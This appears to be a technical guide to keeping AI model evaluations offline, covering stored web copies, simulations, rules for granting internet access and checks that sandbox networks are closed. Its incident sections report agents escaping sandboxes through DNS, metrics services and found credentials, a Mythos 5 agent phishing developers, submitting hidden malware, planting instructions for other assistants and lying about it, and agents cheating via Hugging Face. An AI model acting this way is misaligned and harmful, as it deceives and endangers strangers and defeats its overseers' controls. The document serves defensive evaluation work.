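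A stored copy of web pages can replace the live web for searching and reading. A program downloads the pages, saves each with its date and builds an index. The model's search tool searches only that index, and a request for any other page returns an error. A million pages at 100 KB each would need about 100 GB, which is cheap to store. Choosing useful pages and building a good search tool take much more work. If the tool ranks pages badly, the model may fail because it never sees a relevant page that was saved.

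OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a similar feature, with limits that matter to testers. *Offline web search in ChatGPT* recommends it for stable research, but not for work that needs current information, guaranteed access to a particular web address or "audit-grade evidence". Search Engine Roundtable adds that pages may refresh on different schedules, and that results may not show exactly when a page entered the index.

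If the offline copy of the web is updated during a test, later runs might see different pages from earlier ones. Testers should therefore stop all updates until the comparison is finished. They should also record the date of every page, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the model missed a recent security warning or never had access to it.

Stored pages can still contain mistakes and malicious instructions, as Search Engine Roundtable notes. On a closed network, those instructions can't lead the model to an outsider's system, but they can distract it and lower its score.

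The model also can't interact with a stored page. It can read a form, but it can't submit the form, log in or see what a live database would have returned. This is a real loss for some tests, but it also provides much of the safety benefit, because the model can't submit a sensitive form to a real website the way Claude did.

### Services and people: recordings and simulations

Some tasks need replies from an online service, such as one that looks up who owns a web address. Testers can record such a service by sending it requests through a program that saves each request with its reply. During the test, the program returns the saved reply to any matching request. A person or a simple script should make the recording, because the model under test would need the live connection that the recording is meant to replace. Testers also have to remove any access keys from the saved traffic.

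Replaying recorded responses works well if the model makes the expected requests, but models often don't. Suppose each request has a 95% chance of matching a recording and a run makes 20 requests. If the matches are independent, every request will match in only about 36% of runs. Recordings are also poor at reflecting changes the model makes. If it creates an account and then logs in, the login may still return a saved error for a nonexistent account.

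A simulated website has working software and its own database, so it can support checks that a stored page cannot. WebArena, an independent research project, provides a shop, a forum, a content management system and a software development site that testers can run themselves, along with a map and a wiki. 凤凰网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that WebArena scores the result of each task. If the task is to create a code repository, for example, the scorer checks whether the site now has one that meets the requirements.

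Testers can simulate people too, with a script or a second language model. In a test of whether a model can talk an employee into revealing a password, the second model plays the employee. But the testers decide how gullible the employee is, so if it gives in 30% of the time, this may reflect their instructions more than the tested model's persuasiveness. Comparing some results with those from human volunteers would help, but it adds time and expense.

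| Substitute | What it preserves | How it goes stale | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packages in the image | Use of known tools | New tools and versions appear | Rebuilding and checking the image |
| Frozen package mirror | Choosing and installing tools | The same, across many more packages | Selecting packages and their dependencies |
| Stored web | Searching and reading | Pages change, and new ones appear | Collecting pages and building good search |
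| Recorded service | Realistic replies to expected requests | The real service changes its replies or format | Recording enough requests |
| Simulated website or user | Actions that have consequences | Real sites and people's habits change | Building it, and resetting it for every run |

The setup in the last row needs the most resources for the example suite, because each of the 2,000 runs needs a fresh copy of the site to keep the runs separate. A simulated user that sends 20 messages per run also adds 40,000 model replies.

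Few of the suite's tasks justify that expense. It would be wasteful to build a simulated shop for a task about decoding a file.

### OpenAI's move to a stored web

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes building "an offline world" for its most advanced models. The models practise searching, browsing and using web applications on pages that OpenAI has saved and indexed. OpenAI uses this arrangement for all reinforcement learning of its frontier models and also does not allow live internet access in most evaluations.

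OpenAI says it will no longer train its models on the live internet because alignment research, monitoring and the security of the internet are not yet good enough. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the live internet* (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the responsible approach is to "conduct frontier model training with no internet access". Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about its own evaluations two weeks earlier.

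The announcement followed another escape. On 20 September, an OpenAI research agent was working on a task that involved finding information about people. It used a gap in the filter on domain-name lookups to question an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused work with its strongest models and resumed frontier training and internal use on 1 October.

A stored copy of the web gives a model less reason to look for a way out, but the network blocks still have to stop a model that looks anyway. OpenAI tested its blocks on an isolated copy of its research systems, in some cases by giving agents full control of the machine that hosted their sandbox. According to 凤凰网, one agent still reached outside addresses through a metrics service that the firewall allowed. OpenAI says it can't disconnect its infrastructure completely because it needs outside connections to collect measurements, keep logs and manage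 logins.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said earlier in October that separating AI data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to live inside them, "in Iowa or wherever else". He wasn't sure that the safety benefit justified the burden on a company acting alone. OpenAI's measure is less extreme, because it disconnects the models but keeps the connections that its staff and infrastructure use. Its announcement therefore doesn't prove Adler wrong about disconnecting whole data centres, but it makes it hard to argue that a leading developer has to give its models live web access.

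Evaluators can reuse much of this work, including the saved pages, the index and the search tool. But a stored web that is good enough for training may still be inadequate for a test. In training, a missing page spoils one practice task out of a huge number, and the model can learn to search from the others. In the example suite, the same missing page could ruin all 50 runs of a task and mislead testers about what the model can do.

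A model trained on a stored web may also do better with the search tool it practised on than on the live web, where pages load slowly, sites block automated visitors and search results contain more junk. Testers could check this by giving the model a different tool for searching the same pages. If its success rate drops, some of its apparent skill was familiarity with the original tool.

### The case for live access

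Real attackers download tools, read about newly discovered flaws and look up error messages. If a model is tested without these resources, its score may greatly understate what it could do for a criminal with an ordinary internet connection. For example, if a model solves 20% of tasks offline but would solve 60% online, a developer who sees only the offline score may release it with weak safeguards, which would benefit attackers. It could be reasonable to accept a small risk from a supervised online test to avoid that mistake.

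The problem also gets worse as models improve. A weak model gains little from a search engine because it can't use what it finds, while a strong one can read a report of a flaw published last week, adapt the code in it and try it. That report is too recent to be in the model's training data, so a test that doesn't supply it leaves out some of the most useful information an attacker could have.

Testers may also fail to predict which tools a strong model would use. They can stock a package mirror with the tools they know, but a model might combine obscure packages in a way nobody on the team has considered. If the mirror lacks those packages, the offline test can't measure that approach.

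In August 2026, security firms and AI developers argued publicly about whether to connect the sandboxes used for cyber tests to the internet. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, points out that doing so would reverse a generation of practice. Technology firms have isolated sandboxes so that malicious or untested software can't harm anyone else.

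Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, made the strongest argument for access. He said testers are obliged to find out what models can do, and that this means getting them "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". He and others suggested controlled access for certain models, which is much narrower than opening every test. The argument is good even though Irregular has a commercial interest in realistic testing and its own misconfigurations had just let models attack real companies. Irregular also has more experience running these tests than most of its critics.

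Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, said models were already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not", and that the damage was done. This fairly describes the summer's incidents, but it is a weak argument for more access because the next run can still harm someone new. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, said there might be victims nobody knows about and that "we don't really know the scale of the problem".

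UK AISI had already acted on the realism argument by letting agents find their own tools online, OpenAI reports. But testers can use a large frozen mirror of the web to measure how well agents find tools, without letting them download the tools from the live internet. The mirror can include last week's security reports if testers update it just before the suite starts. Most of what agents need under Lahav's argument is software and information that testers can copy.

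Offline substitutes can't copy everything. A real attacker can rent a server, open an account under a false name, deceive a stranger or take over someone else's computer to reach other targets. Simulations of these activities are crude, so offline tests measure them badly. But these activities are also the most likely to harm or involve outsiders, and a tester who wants to measure them with live internet access needs a stronger reason than general realism.

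Malware analysts have long faced a similar problem. Some malicious programs do nothing if they can't contact the server that controls them, so running them in a sealed sandbox reveals very little. Analysts often simulate the services these programs expect. This doesn't always work, but it shows that an isolated test can still be realistic.

### How live access damages the measurement

Realism improves a test only if the score still measures the intended skill, and CAISI's warning that agents may look up the answers is well founded. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar, Michael et al., 2025) studied search-enabled agents on three well-known question-and-answer benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the benchmark data, including the correct answers, on Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.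 They also found signs that answers might be leaking from other sources, so blocking one site may not be enough.

Those benchmarks did not test hacking, where the effect could be larger because people often publish detailed solutions after capture-the-flag competitions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their test tasks. A model that succeeds this way has shown real hacking skill, but its score on the original task no longer measures what the testers wanted to measure.

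Suppose 10 of the example suite's 40 tasks have solutions online. The model normally solves each of the 10 half the time. With live access, it finds the solution in half of its runs and succeeds in all of those, so its success rate on these tasks rises to 75% and the suite's average rises by 6.25 percentage points.

Changing the flag for every run stops a model from copying an old one, but the model can still follow a published explanation of the method. A stored copy of the web is a better option because testers can search it for the names of the 40 tasks and distinctive pieces of their code, then remove any solutions before the first run, which they can't do on the live internet.

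If a task is meant to show whether a model can exploit a publicly known flaw, finding and using the public report is part of the skill, but looking up the answer is cheating if the task stands in for a flaw that nobody has explained. Testers need to decide which case applies before they see the scores, or they may be tempted to call a result legitimate because they like it.

The live web also changes between tests. Suppose each of the 40 tasks depends on one outside page or service that has a 2% chance per month of changing enough to affect the result. After a year, about 9 of the tasks would have changed. If a new model then scores higher than last year's, some of the improvement may come from a better tutorial published since then. The testers can't settle this by rerunning the old model, because they can't give it access to the web as it was last year.

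Even two runs on the same day can differ, because a site may limit requests, show different results to different visitors or go offline for an hour. Runs can also share information online, as UK AISI's agents did through their GitHub accounts. The result may then look more precise than it is, because the usual error calculation assumes independent runs.

A live test can't be repeated exactly, but it may still be the better choice for finding out what a model can do on today's internet, since a repeatable offline test measures something different. Testers who use live access for realism should save every page the model receives. Without those pages, other researchers can't check where a success came from.

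### Comparing a frozen tool set with a stored web

Testers can keep the network closed and still measure part of what live access would add. They run two versions of the example suite with the same model, one with a frozen tool set and one with the same tools plus a large stored collection of web pages. Each task gets 50 runs in each version, for 4,000 runs in total. The prompts and limits stay the same, apart from a note about the search tool.

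For each of the 40 tasks, the difference is the success rate with the stored web minus the rate with the tools alone. The result for the suite is the average of these differences.

Using the same tasks in both versions matters because some capture-the-flag tasks are far harder than others. Suppose success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. If testers ran 20 tasks with only the tools and the other 20 with the stored web, chance differences in difficulty between the two groups would alone add a standard error of about 11 points. Comparing each task with itself removes this error and leaves mainly the randomness of the runs, which at success rates near 50% gives the average difference a standard error of about 1.6 points.

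Suppose the model solves 46% of runs with the tools alone and 52% with the stored web. The difference is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9. The stored web almost certainly helped on these 40 tasks.

Whether it would help on other tasks is less certain. The average gain would be 6 points whether every task improved by 6 or six tasks improved by 40 and the other 34 didn't improve. In the second case, the result depends heavily on those six tasks being in the suite. If the testers treat the 40 tasks as a sample of many similar ones, the interval widens to roughly 0 to 12 points.

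The testers should then read transcripts from the tasks that improved most. If the model opened a manual and used it to fix a command, the stored web made the test more realistic. If it opened a published solution, the testers missed a page when they cleaned the collection. Suppose published solutions produced all of the gain in two of the six tasks. After the testers remove those pages and repeat the 100 runs, the average gain falls from 6 points to about 4.

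The difference on any single task is weak evidence. With 50 runs in each version, it has a standard error of up to 10 points, so about two of the 40 tasks could appear to change by 20 points or more by chance. Repeating the runs for those tasks is an easy way to check whether the changes are real.

| Result with the stored web | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher, mostly because of manuals and security reports | The tools-only score understates what the model can do with information | How much more the live web would add |
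| Higher, mostly because of published solutions | The collection needs cleaning | Whether other information helps |
| No clear change, and the model searched little or often met missing pages | Very little | Whether better search or more pages would help |
| No clear change, although the model found and read relevant pages | Information is probably not what holds the model back on these tasks | Whether new tools or outside services would help |
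| Lower | Searching distracted the model or used up its budget | Whether a larger budget would reverse the result |

A bigger collection can help with the first and third rows. If the success rate is 46% with no pages, 51% with 10,000 pages, 52% with a million and 52% with ten million, adding more pages of the same kind would probably do little. These rates don't show how much the model would gain from pages that the collector systematically missed, such as those behind a login, so testers should also check which addresses the model requested but didn't get.

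The comparison can't measure the full effect of live access because neither version has it. A live connection would add new tools, working accounts, rented computers and other people's systems, but also obstacles that a stored web lacks, including blocked requests and slow sites. The success rate with live access could therefore be higher or lower than the rate with the stored web. Even if the testers measured the 6-point gain perfectly, it would be wrong to call it "the effect of internet access".

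The second set of runs could also cost up to another $100,000 in model calls. Running each task ten times with the stored web, alongside the original 50 runs with tools alone, would need only 400 extra runs and cost up to $20,000. The 95% margin of error would then be about 5 points instead of 3, so the comparison could detect a large gain but not a small one.

### When the missing part matters

Testers don't always need to know the exact effect of live access, because many scores would lead to the same decision. Suppose a developer will strengthen its safeguards if the model can solve at least 60% of the suite. If the model solves 70% with tools alone, a higher score online wouldn't change the decision to strengthen them.

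A low score is harder to interpret, but testers can give the model more help than an attacker would normally find. An expert could choose the best documents for each task, install the right tools and provide a hint. If the success rate rises only from 20% to 35% with this help, live access would probably not take it past 60%. It still could if the tasks depend on outside services, so testers should check why the remaining runs failed.

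The difficult case is a model that solves 50% of tasks with tools alone and 75% with expert help, because an attacker's results could fall on either side of the threshold. A live test might settle the question, but it could expose strangers to a model attacking systems with its safeguards off. The developer could instead assume the higher figure and strengthen the safeguards. If that assumption were too pessimistic, the stricter filters would needlessly inconvenience legitimate users by refusing some harmless requests.

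## Granting internet access case by case

If offline results don't settle an important decision, testers may have a good reason to ask for a live connection. Someone then has to decide whether to allow it, for which runs and for how long. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range tests had internet access by default. One of those tests is the best evidence so far of what can happen when testers deliberately allow internet access.

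### UK AISI's July 2026 test

The test compared a new cyber range with an existing one. UK AISI ran seven models on the two ranges 122 times in total, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from the institute's other systems. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. Their prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several out-of-scope systems.

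UK AISI gave agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' classifiers. The institute's technical report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes the internet access as a "deliberate part" of the testing.

UK AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but the prompt contained no rules about what they could and couldn't do on the public internet. The institute says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

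Some prompts had another fault, which led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. This can't fully explain what happened, because in some runs agents went beyond the scope even though they had the instructions they needed for the intended solution.

### The 19 unsanctioned actions

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Most of the 19 came from one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

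That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software to reach the people or systems that use it. It chose an open-source project unrelated to the test. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* (2026) describes how the agent opened several GitHub accounts, submitted a code change with hidden malware and praised the change from other accounts it controlled. It also emailed the project's developers under invented names. When a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history and claimed it had included the malicious part by accident.

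The agent also sent messages and files to real people through a file-transfer service, and planted instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might follow them. Agents in separate runs began to cooperate through GitHub. One wrote rules asking the others to share solutions and not to use up the site's request limits.

Sol's two actions were less serious. In the first, it used a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public, and it registered accounts with outside network services. In the second, it made a server in its own test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for the range. The setup didn't work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server. The attempt still shows that a connection opened for downloads can also let outsiders in.

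UK AISI found no real-world harm. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. But strangers had to spend time on an attack that a government body had accidentally caused, and GitHub had to help remove what the agents left behind. UK AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful.

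The agents had much broader internet access than they needed to download tools, which doesn't require sending email, opening accounts or submitting code to a stranger's project. If the test team had written down "agents need to download tools", a reviewer could have offered a frozen package mirror, or at least a download-only connection.

### Would an instruction have been enough?

In UK AISI's October analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much the missing information mattered. They restarted the model from just before it submitted the malicious code. In long runs, the harness periodically replaces the transcript with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of room. They edited that summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was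 real. A simulator with no internet access answered the model's commands.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples.

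The instruction therefore had a much bigger effect than the facts did, and leaving it out of the original prompt probably contributed to the incident. But the instruction was not a reliable barrier. With only 25 samples, the true failure rate could be between about 3% and 31%, and even 3% is far too high for a test with hundreds of runs. The experiment may slightly understate how well instructions work, since testers would normally put one in the prompt, where a model might give it more weight.

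Mythos 5 also explained away evidence. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although plenty of human programmers use such files. Across all models, every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

### The new access rules

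In its August report, UK AISI promised to give its cyber ranges the fine-grained network controls that its other evaluations already had, and said that staff would have to justify internet access. On 1 October, it reported that it had made the promised changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and had worked on how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations. Later that month, UK AISI (2026) added in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

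Turning internet access off by default shifts the burden of making a case from people who want the network closed to people who want it open. Developers have given different answers about what counts as a good enough reason to open it.

Anthropic puts a condition on internet access for outside evaluators testing pre-release models. If an evaluator needs access, Anthropic will work with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs in which the model goes outside its declared scope. OpenAI offers high-risk workloads cached content instead of a live connection. In August it also promised to review how it assesses requests for internet access in third-party tests.

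Anthropic's condition allows more realistic tests, but the monitor would have to miss very few harmful actions for "reliably" to hold. At the rate UK AISI saw with Mythos 5, about 10 of 50 runs would go out of scope. If the monitor misses the first harmful action in 5% of those runs, there is a 40% chance that it misses at least one. Reducing that chance to below 1% would require a miss rate of about 1 in 1,000. Stopping a run after a harmful action doesn't help much, because evaluators can't recall an email that a stranger has already read.

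Attacks are also harder to detect if the model has convinced itself that its target is fictional. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that attacked the maintainer included explicit consideration of real-world harm, so a monitor that relies on signs of doubt would miss many attacks.

OpenAI's approach depends less on catching bad behaviour, as long as the cache can't pass requests on. It would make sense to offer a cached copy first and apply Anthropic's condition only to requests it can't meet.

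### Deciding on a request

Once the test team has documented its need for access, the approver has to weigh the expected information gain against the worst plausible harm, though the two are hard to measure in the same units.

If the reviewer thinks the result has only a 10% chance of changing a decision, then nine times out of ten outsiders would bear the risk without any decision changing. The test must also be able to detect the effect. With 50 offline and 50 live runs of one task, and success rates near the middle of the range, the gain must be about 27 percentage points for the testers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For that reason alone, the reviewer should reject a request to look for a 5-point gain with 50 runs of each kind.

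One good argument for live access, largely separate from the need for tools, is that a model may behave differently if it realises that a test is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. If that is typical of future models, simulations may reveal less and less about how they act on the real internet. In its live test, UK AISI uncovered deception of real people that it had never seen before.

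But this is a weak reason to repeat the experience. Nobody designed the July test to measure deception, and the simulations later reproduced the same kind of attack without involving anyone outside. If testers want to know how a model treats strangers, they can recruit volunteers, though this would be slower and the volunteers would probably be more suspicious than people usually are.

To estimate the worst plausible harm, the approver should assume that the model will try to misuse the connection and ask what the route would let it do. Past behaviour helps here. In the simulated scenarios, the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider varied enormously:

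| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

An internet access exception that is tolerable for one model may therefore be reckless for another, including its successor. The low rates should be read with caution because the newer Anthropic models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test, and the researchers can't say how much of the improvement this explains. In Anthropic's own simulation, which counted a wider range of harmful actions, Opus 5's rate was 31%. A high rate can justify refusing access, but a rate near zero isn't enough to justify granting it.

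The approver should be independent of the test team, because the team has a deadline and wants its result. UK AISI says the agents' behaviour was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated, and someone who didn't design the test may find it easier to imagine the model ignoring the design. The approver also needs to be able to read network rules. A small organisation with nobody who is both qualified and uninvolved could ask a partner organisation to review its requests.

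Any approval needs conditions that software can enforce, unlike "use the internet responsibly". Anthropic recommends that prompts state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions, such as an instruction not to access the internet, rather than claim that there is no internet. The approval should also have an expiry time, when the route closes automatically.

After the test, someone should compare how the runs used the internet with the need stated in the request. If 45 of the 50 runs never used the connection, the team will have a hard time justifying it again.

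### Between closed and open

A reviewer who agrees that an evaluation needs internet access can still limit that access. Five common ways of doing so would each have changed something in UK AISI's test, but none would have been enough alone.

| Option | What it could have stopped in July | What it fails to prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named destinations | Email, file transfers and other services left off the list | Misuse of a site on the list |
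| Read-only requests | Code changes, comments and new accounts on GitHub | Data leaving inside a request, and sites that act on one |
| Human approval of each action | The malicious code change, if the reviewer recognised it | Harm built up from harmless-looking steps |
| Time limit | Anything after the deadline | Anything before it, and whatever the agent leaves online |
| Disposable accounts | The need for agents to open accounts of their own | Agents opening more accounts anyway, and misuse of the ones they have |

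A list of named destinations would have helped less than one might expect, because the worst of the attack took place on GitHub. GitHub hosts many security tools, so a list written for agents that need to download tools would probably have included it.

Read-only access would have blocked that part of the attack. To enforce it, the proxy must inspect encrypted requests, or it can't distinguish reading a page from submitting a form. OpenAI has reported that a model limited to read-only requests still changed live systems, so this option is much safer when testers also limit access to a short list of sites and check how each site responds to read requests.

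The volume of requests makes it difficult for a person to approve each one. According to The Record, the 122 runs produced more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,740 per run. If 1 message in 20 led to an outside request, 50 runs would produce about 4,350 requests. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 36 hours, and 30 seconds isn't long enough to find hidden malware. Approving each request makes more sense for rare actions, such as sending a message, than for every page a model tries to read.

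A time limit on internet access is useful mainly because it ends access that people forget to revoke. It does little to stop a fast attack. All of the unsanctioned activity in UK AISI's test took place within four days, so most of it could have happened before a 72-hour limit expired.

Testers create a disposable account for one test and delete it afterwards. The account holds no real data, and its profile can include contact details that the site's owner can use. But its messages still reach real people, and some sites forbid such accounts. Deleting the account may also remove evidence that the site's owner needs, so testers should save a record of its activity first.

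Some evidence suggests that practical obstacles work even against the most aggressive model. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack in the simulated scenarios, its reasoning was mostly about practical barriers, such as being unable to get an email account. Several other models, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, mainly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. Blocking sign-ups and messages would probably stop many attacks by a model like Mythos 5, but the same evidence suggests that it would attack more often wherever the restrictions had a gap.

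### An exception record for one task

Suppose the team running the example suite requests live internet access for Task 31, which tests whether a model can find a company's forgotten server from public records. The team owns the fictional company's domain name, so it can't belong to anyone else, and the server is inside the closed network.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Request | 50 runs of Task 31 with one pre-release model and reduced safeguards |
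| Destinations | A search service for website certificates, a domain registration lookup and a public archive of security advisories |
| Result lost without access | The suite's only measurement of this skill |
| Alternatives tried | 50 offline runs with recorded replies. In 31 runs the model made a query that had no saved reply, and it solved the task in 7 of those. It solved 14 of the other 19 |
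| Expected gain | The offline success rate is 42%. If missing replies caused the difference, live access could raise it to about 74%. The developer will add a safeguard if the rate is above 60% |
| Worst plausible harm | The model breaks into one of the three services and uses it to reach other systems |
| Approver | A security engineer outside the test team, with no responsibility for the release date |
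| Conditions | Read-only requests through a proxy, at most 200 per run; no accounts or credentials; written consent from the three services; permitted sites and uses stated in the prompt; a staff member and an automatic monitor watching every run; the first out-of-scope action closes the route for all runs |
| Expiry | 72 hours after the route opens, or at the end of the last run if that is sooner. A new model version needs a new request |
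| Review | Within a week, comparing the requests made with the stated need |
| Reason to refuse | The team could build a searchable local copy of the same public records in about two weeks |

If each run takes four hours, the team can do 17 runs in parallel on each of the first two days and 16 on the third, while staff are present. The route then has to be open for only about 12 of the 72 hours. The limit of 10,000 requests works out to about 14 a minute while the runs are active, which a public service should be able to handle.

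The case for access is fairly good. A possible gain of 32 points is large enough for 50 runs to detect, and it could move the result across the developer's threshold. But the comparison behind that figure probably overstates the gain. A model that is doing badly makes more queries and is therefore more likely to make one with no saved reply, so some of those 31 runs would probably have failed anyway.

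The harm is unlikely but hard to rule out. If the model has a 1% chance per run of attacking one of the services, the chance of at least one attempt in 50 runs is about 40%. A read-only proxy would presumably block most attempts. The services have agreed to take part, but their other users have not.

The approver should refuse this request. The recordings failed because they couldn't answer unexpected queries, and a searchable local copy would fix that. The copy would also save staff time by the third model. Building it would take one person two weeks, or about 80 hours. If two people supervise the 12 hours of live runs and the paperwork takes another six hours, each exception takes 30 hours, so exceptions for three models would take 90.

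A release date five days away would make little difference, because the developer could add the safeguard now and remove it if the local test shows it was unnecessary. The request would be much stronger if the team had already built the local copy and could show that the model still failed because of something only the live services provide.

### Delay, habit and comparability

A careful review takes time that testers may not have. A two-day review could use up most of the 48 to 72 hours that Irregular usually gets for testing. Teams can avoid some of the delay by submitting requests before the model arrives, since the destinations and offline alternatives rarely depend on the model. Once the model arrives, the approver only has to judge how dangerous the connection would be with that model.

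That arrangement can make the final approval a formality, because most approvals will turn out fine whether or not anyone read the request properly. If 1 in 200 approvals leads to harm, an approver who handles 50 requests a year will see a bad outcome about once in four years, too rarely to learn from. Anthropic found a related problem with its training environments. Human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Those reviewers weren't handling requests for internet access, but they were also making repeated judgements under pressure from a growing workload.

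An organisation could check whether approvers review requests carefully by occasionally submitting one with a serious flaw, such as a destination that the task doesn't need. If the approver lets it through, the organisation has found the problem without exposing anyone to risk. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because test teams may have learned not to submit bad requests.

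Exceptions can also become permanent. If a team opens four routes a month and forgets to close 10% of them, about five will still be open by mistake after a year. Automatic expiry solves this, unless renewal is also automatic. Renewal should therefore require the same evidence as a new request, plus a review of what the previous exception achieved.

Expiry dates on exceptions won't show when a risk judgement has become outdated. UK AISI had considered the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The risk could grow without anyone deciding to accept more of it, because the models changed under the same rule. The institute then began scanning about 40,000 past evaluation samples for similar behaviour. Tying each exception to a model version would at least require someone to reconsider the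 risk when a more capable model arrives.

Finally, exceptions make scores harder to compare. If live access raised the success rate on Task 31 from 42% to 74%, the suite's average would rise by only 0.8 points, but anyone comparing two models on that task could mistake the effect of the connection for an improvement in skill. Closing a network that used to be open causes the same problem in reverse, so UK AISI can't safely compare new results from a restricted range with old ones from an open range unless it reruns an older model under the new rules.

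The simplest policy is to run every model on the closed version and report any live result separately. For Task 31, that means 50 extra runs, which would cost up to $2,500 at $50 each. This policy matters most for an institute that tests models from several developers, because one developer may agree to a live connection that another refuses. Without closed results for both developers' models, a ranking would partly reflect which developer had allowed more access.

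## Checking the environment before the first run

Models were reaching the internet from Irregular's test environments as early as January 2026, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July. Anthropic later said that carefully validating every internet path before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Evaluators have to do this check on the running environment, because its actual internet access can differ from what the settings specify.

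### Why a configuration file is not proof

A sandbox's configuration file can be correct while its network is open. The system may have loaded an older version of the file, or another file may override it. Kubernetes accepts a network rule even if the cluster's networking software can't enforce it, in which case the rule has no effect. The file also doesn't cover the machines around the sandbox, such as the package server that gave OpenAI's ExploitGym runs an indirect route to the internet.

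Settings also change after someone approves them. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from human error, or from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, so confirming once that a boundary holds isn't enough. Anthropic asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

### Testing whether the network is closed

Testers should first export the settings from the running system and compare them with the version the reviewer approved. Any difference should delay the launch until someone explains it. This applies even if the change makes the network stricter, because it may break a task.

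They then start a sandbox exactly as they would for a real run, but without the model, and run a script that attempts each kind of outbound connection. A firewall that blocks ordinary web requests may still allow other traffic.

| Attempt | Fault it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| A web request to a named site | The outbound block is missing |
| Connections to numeric addresses, in both the older and newer formats (IPv4 and IPv6) | The block only stops name lookups, or covers only one format |
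| A lookup of a domain name the team owns | The name service passes lookups to outside servers |
| Traffic of kinds that web browsers don't use | The firewall rules cover only web traffic |
| A request to the cloud provider's internal credential address | The sandbox can borrow its host's permissions |
| A request for a file that a permitted service doesn't hold | The service fetches it from the internet |
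| A call to each tool the model will have | A tool works outside the sandbox's network rules |

The script has to run from every machine the model could control and with every credential the task contains. Anthropic reports that its internal research model reached the internet through the target machines, as did the early version of Opus 4.6. By action 30 of 1,881, Mythos 5 had got online with credentials it found inside the task. Only the Opus 4.7 incident began on a machine with direct internet access. A script that tested only the model's starting machine might have missed the problem in the other three incidents.

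A script inside the sandbox can report a failed connection even though its data reached an outside server, because a firewall may let a request leave and block only the reply. To detect this, testers need their own receiving server outside the test network and a domain name whose lookups they can log. If each attempt carries a different random label, they can match anything that arrives to the attempt that caused it. Someone other than the network's builder should read these logs, along with those of the firewall and the package server.

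If the outside logs are empty, either the network is closed or the receiving server wasn't working. Testers can find out which by building a copy of the environment, opening its network and running the script again. Every attempt should succeed. If one kind still fails, its earlier clean result is meaningless, and testers need to repair that part of the test. They should keep real keys out of the open copy, never run a model in it, and delete it straight afterwards.

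Testers can also use the copy to check whether two traffic blocks work independently. They turn off one block, run the script with the other still in place, then repeat the test with the blocks swapped. If any traffic gets out in either run, the environment has only one working layer instead of the two its design calls for.

The last check is a search for stray credentials. Testers can plant five fake keys first to find out how well the search works. If it finds only four, it could easily miss a real one. Testers should remove any real credential they find unless the task needs it. In that case, they need to rerun the connection script with that credential, because it may open a route that was closed before.

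The connection script is quick enough to run in every sandbox. If it takes 30 seconds, running it in each of the example suite's 2,000 sandboxes adds about 17 hours, or 0.2%, to the suite's 8,000 hours of machine time. The harness should delete the script before the model starts, because it lists possible ways out of the sandbox that the model could try.

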